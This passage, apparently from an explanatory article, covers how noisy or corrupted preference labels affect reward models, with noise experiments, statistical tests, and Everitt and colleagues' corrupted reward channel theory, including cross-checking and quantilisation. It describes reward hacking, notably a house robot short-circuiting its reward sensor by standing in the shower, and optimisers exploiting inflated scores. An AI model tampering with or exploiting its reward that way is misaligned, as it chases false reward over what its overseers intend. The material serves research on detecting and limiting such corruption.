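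Wen and colleagues also give a simple model of the loss, in which a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. As with attenuation, the share of a high score that reflects true reward is then, on average, the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. Under these assumptions, the share is about 0.90 for a reward model with 90 per cent accuracy, 0.50 at 75 per cent and 0.21 at 65 per cent. In the experiments, however, the true reward fell in some combinations as selection became stronger, which independent normal noise can't explain.

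### Tests that do detect corruption

The swaps in Wu's experiment were detectable even at 10 per cent. McNemar's test compares two models on the same test pairs by counting the pairs that only one of them ranks correctly. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these pairs. With the average figures above, the clean model would be right on about 522 and the corrupted model on about 445, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 75 trials. In Wu's comparisons, the test found a difference 64 per cent of the time at 10 per cent swaps, and every time at 20 per cent or more. A test that used all five DeBERTa runs at each rate detected every level of corruption.

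Both tests need a model known to be clean, or several trained models to compare, and developers rarely have either. A difference between models also doesn't show which one is wrong. The reward margin alone can't replace these tests, since a low margin could mean that many labels are false or that the answers are close in quality. A random audit of the records takes fewer resources because it requires no extra models.

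### Why noise percentages are hard to compare

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report much greater tolerance of noise than Wu's reward margins suggest. Their labels have seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns the boundaries between levels together with the reward function. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones, then tested the model on two public benchmarks with unaltered labels.

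Replacing a label at random does not always flip it. A two-way label has an even chance of staying the same, so replacing half of the labels flips only a quarter of them. With seven levels, a random replacement reverses the direction of a preference three times in seven, keeps it three times in seven and produces a tie once in seven. The second column below applies this to labels that were not originally ties.

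| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

"50 per cent noise" therefore destroys all the information in Wu's experiment but reverses only about a fifth of the preferences here. The last row is close to chance because the labels there are as likely to reverse a preference as to preserve its direction.

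Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, even when they moved every label. Each label was equally likely to move either way, so most of the shifts cancelled out, although they call this systematic noise. A one-level shift also can't turn a preference into its opposite. These shifts are therefore much milder than the errors of an interface that always records ratings one level too high. The highest score came from moving every label, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly chance variation between training runs.

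The models also differed in the size of their errors, which accuracy does not measure. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, in which it scored the worse answer 3.83 higher on average. The seven-level method made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50. Part of the difference in gaps may only reflect scale, because multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the gaps but not the rankings.

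Noise already in a dataset also complicates comparisons. If 12.5 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, swapping another 10 per cent at random raises the total to 20 per cent rather than 22.5, because some swaps correct wrong labels.

Related research has measured the effect of noise in training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added noise to the test results used as rewards and found an average loss of less than 1 point at noise rates of 5 to 20 per cent, with a large drop once noise reached 40 per cent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead increased the share of incorrect annotations. It found measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent and no safe threshold. These results appear to conflict but may not, since the first paper's 95 per cent interval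 at 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The effect of noise also depends on how accuracy is measured. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that at 40 per cent noise, success on a single attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 per cent, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts did not fall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which making every reference answer wrong, using the model's own mistakes, lowered accuracy by only 9.8 points. Interpreting a noise rate therefore requires knowing the kind of error, the existing noise, the task and the measure.

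### The worst case

These experiments spread errors at random or according to a rule that the researchers chose. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can guarantee if the errors may be anywhere. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the reward the agent sees may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

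Without any assumption about the errors, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every true reward function R has an opposite, 1 − R, and some pattern of corruption makes the two produce identical observations. The agent then behaves the same way in both cases, so if it earns a total of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The earlier result about a utility function and its opposite has the same form.

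An agent can do badly even when only a few of the rewards it observes are false. Everitt and colleagues assume that few states are corrupt, that high rewards are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They consider one agent that maximizes the observed reward and another that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can still lose 0.99 per step in the worst case, because it settles on one state after exploring and can't tell from its observations whether that state is corrupt.

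Random recording errors will seldom produce the worst case. But a program that searches for the highest score is more likely to find options whose scores are too high, which moves the result towards the worst case. How far it moves depends on whether the program can exploit the errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes programming tests that accepted some wrong answers. These errors inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and the inflation did not grow over 800 training steps.

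### Cross-checking the sources

Everitt and colleagues' first solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q sources gives the true reward. One source known to be safe is also enough.

This guarantee requires a reliable upper limit on the number of corrupt sources and exact agreement among the correct ones. Such a limit is hard to establish when sources share a fault. Three logs of the same faulty interface count as three corrupt sources, so a guaranteed majority would need at least seven sources. Random noise makes correct sources disagree, although repeated observations can reduce the noise.

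Learning from a person's actions may not provide the cross-check. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that always misreads a person's action in one of two states. The agent's observations fit equally well whether the person prefers that state or is trying to leave it and being misread. The other state provides no evidence about the preference. If the agent considers misreading the less likely explanation, it will choose the wrong state and stay there.

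Cross-checking also takes time and money for each independent source of evidence. The proof shows that the expected learning time is at most 4D · A^(2D) · S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the longest expected journey between two states. With ten states, four actions and a D of 3, the limit is about 49 million steps. A sensible plan would usually need far fewer, since the proof relies on random exploration.

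### Choosing at random among good options

Where cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. Instead of taking the option with the highest observed reward, the agent chooses at random among all those above a threshold δ. If good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably choose a good one. With the best threshold, the average loss per step is at most

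1 − (1 − √c)²,

where c is the share of states that are corrupt. The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, but 0.19 at 1 per cent and 0.53 at 10 per cent. The guarantee is therefore weak at many of the error rates found in preference data.

The guarantee also depends on good options being common. For every δ, at most a share δ of the states may have a true reward below δ, so at least half must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The agent must also be able to stay in the state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues have a version without these two conditions, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee can be much weaker.

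The test of the simple version used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that seeks the highest observed reward. The last row is calculated for an agent that is equally likely to settle on the corrupt tile or any one of the goal tiles.

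| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92 in all three settings, but its true reward was almost zero. Quantilisation did much better with two or four goals, roughly matching an even choice. With one goal it did worse than an even choice, especially at the higher thresholds. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that happens to settle on the corrupt tile gets no true reward there.

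An agent that randomizes among high-scoring options gives up some reward when the scores are right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomization does not help if the corrupt states are random. Suppose a program picks at random from the eight highest-scoring of 64 answers instead of taking the top one. If the scores have independent normal noise, the program gives up about 30 per cent of the improvement in true reward and gains no protection. The method helps when a few options have scores that are far too high.

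### Which measure to demand

The right test depends on how the analyst will use the estimate. For all three uses below, the test needs some choices that come from a source other than the suspect recorder, or that someone has checked against the original events.

1. **To predict choices**, demand agreement with checked held-out choices. With 400 of them and a score of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 points. Calculate the score separately for each site, device and type of choice, because an average can hide concentrated errors. If the aim is only to forecast what the same log will show, unchecked records are enough.
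2. **To advise the agent**, demand a limit on the error in the utility differences that the advice depends on. Ask the agent to make some of those trade-offs directly, such as the single good against the bundle. Then calculate the largest loss under any utility function that the evidence still allows. If the loss is too large, ask more questions before recommending anything.
3. **To optimize**, demand a measurement of the utility lost on the options that the program actually selects, since tests on ordinary options may miss the errors it exploits. The judge must not have learned from the same records. Increase the number of candidates or the amount of training in stages, and stop when the independent score stops rising, even if the program's own score is still going up. Without an independent judge, use the estimate only to exclude clearly bad options, or choose at random among the good ones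 if there is reason to think that few of them are falsely scored.
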